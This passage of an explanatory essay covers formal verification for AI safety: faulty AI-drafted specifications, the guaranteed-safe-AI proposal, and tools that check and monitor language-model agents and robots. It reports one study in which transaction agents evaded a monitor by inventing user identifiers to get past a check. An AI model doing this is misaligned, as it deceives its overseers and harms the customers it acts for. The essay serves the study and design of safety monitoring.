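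Even with a 98.8% accuracy rate, a large system can easily have at least one wrong translation. If a vehicle has 100 requirements and each translation independently has a 98.8% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 30%.

A small error can be enough. Suppose the requirement is that a drone may fire at a target only after an officer has approved that target. The correct specification is

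> whenever the drone fires at *t*, an officer has already approved *t*.

An AI drafts this instead:

> whenever the drone fires at *t*, an officer has already approved some target *s*.

One possible plan has three steps: the officer approves target A, the drone fires at A, and the drone fires at B. A verifier can correctly prove that this plan meets the drafted specification, even though nobody approved target B.

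Similar errors happen in mathematics, where statements are usually far more precise than military orders. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. A proof checker can't detect this because it checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches what the paper's readers expect.

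*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends checking that AI-drafted specifications are well formed, consistent and satisfiable, that each traces back to a system requirement, and that they agree with the system's observed behaviour. The faulty drone specification is well formed, consistent and easy to satisfy. Exposing the fault requires testing the specification on a plan that should fail, such as the three steps above.

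Engineers could also have two different models each draft the specification, then use a solver to search for a plan that one draft permits and the other forbids. If only one draft contained the error, the solver could return the plan that fires at B. An officer could then say whether the plan is acceptable without reading any logic. If both models had made the same mistake, the solver would find no difference.

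Writing a specification can expose design faults before any code exists. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers working on the Monad blockchain describe trying to prove a rule about transaction fees with only a design document, and finding a fault in the design within weeks. Their first proof was about a model of the fee checks, and they later proved that the C++ function matched that model. A perception network has no such function to check against a specification, whether a person or a language model drafts it.

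### Guaranteed safe AI

If AI can write proofs, verifiers and specifications, it might help to produce a complete guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their guarantee has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and
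- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The TaxiNet analysis described earlier has this form on a small scale. The image generator and motion model together are the world model, the runway edges define the specification, and reachability analysis is the verification method. The larger proposal extends this approach to far more capable systems, with AI doing much of the work of building the three parts.

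The main objection is that the world model will be wrong. Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that the physical world is too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees.

Supporters can reply that the model need not be exact. It can include a range of possibilities, and the verifier can prove a limit on the probability of harm instead of proving that harm is impossible. Monitors can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a backup when the two diverge. These methods work for uncertainty that engineers can describe, such as how slippery a road might be, but less well for something they never thought to include, which a monitor may detect only when it is too late to act.

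Critics also doubt that anyone can write a specification of harm. The best response is to start with tasks where people largely agree on the limits. For example, a power grid has to keep voltages and currents within known ranges and meet demand, so engineers can specify much of its function as well as its safety. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop tools for this approach.

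Progress in 2026 mostly strengthens the case for the verifier. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries show that AI can produce very large proofs about a precise model of a processor. Processors follow a published instruction set, but there are no comparable published rules for how pedestrians behave at a crossing.

### Robots and agents built on language models

Some robots now use a language model to plan their actions and a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to interpret camera images. Verification tools cannot yet prove properties of such models directly. Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network at VNN-COMP 2026, and their tasks are too open-ended to specify completely.

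*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends placing an explicit record of the surroundings between the models and the controls. For the robot with the cup, this record might state that cup 3 is red, is on the table, and is not being held. The language model proposes a plan, and conventional software checks it against the record and rules such as never taking a cup from somebody's hand.

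Engineers can verify the checking software, but the check is reliable only if the record is accurate. If the vision-language model overlooks the owner's hand, the plan passes and the robot takes the cup. The check also assumes that each action has its stated effect, so "pick up cup 3" counts as a success even if the gripper would drop the cup.

Most existing work verifies plans and permitted actions in this way. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models, which are programs that choose and carry out a series of actions. They include the following tools:

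| Tool | What it checks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProof | Fixed workflows, before use | 55% of 18 workflows failed a rule on human approval |
| VerifyLLM | Robot plans, before use | Detects missing prerequisites, position errors and redundant actions |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against rules | Eliminated hazardous actions by robots in its tests |
| Agent-C | The order of actions | Raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% |
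| ProbGuard | The probability of a future violation | Cut unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65% |

AgentProof checks workflows with up to 5,000 steps and decision points in less than a second, but the designers must have fixed the workflow in advance, and most agents choose their next step while running. VerifyLLM uses a language model to examine a plan through a sliding window of actions, and a window of five worked best. If a robot locks a door in its first action and needs to go through it in its ninth, no window of five contains both actions.

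The verified systems in the review handle between 5 and 30 actions. Longer plans are harder to verify because the environment may respond to each action in more than one way. With two possible responses per action, a plan of 5 actions has 32 possible outcomes, a plan of 30 has about a billion, and a plan of 100 has about 10<sup>30</sup>. Verifiers can save work by merging identical situations, but Dantas and colleagues found no study that had checked plans with hundreds of actions, which realistic software tasks may need.

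Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't get the task done. Dantas and colleagues recommend measuring the

> safe success rate = tasks completed correctly without breaking a safety rule / all tasks.

This measure is close to a statistical form of functional correctness, because an agent that does nothing scores zero. In one study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The agents found other unsafe routes, for example by inventing user identifiers to get past a check. Even at a 94% blocking rate, an agent that makes ten unsafe attempts during a task would get at least one past the monitor 46% of the time, assuming each attempt is blocked independently.

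Agent-C did better by steering the model to a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. With it, GPT-5 completed 70.6% of its tasks, up from 66.1%. What a monitor does after it finds a violation may therefore matter as much as how many violations it finds. Both results come from single studies, newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main claims as very low.

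A robot also has fewer alternatives than a transaction-processing program. If a rule forbids it from lifting a box while someone is nearby, its only permitted action may be to wait.
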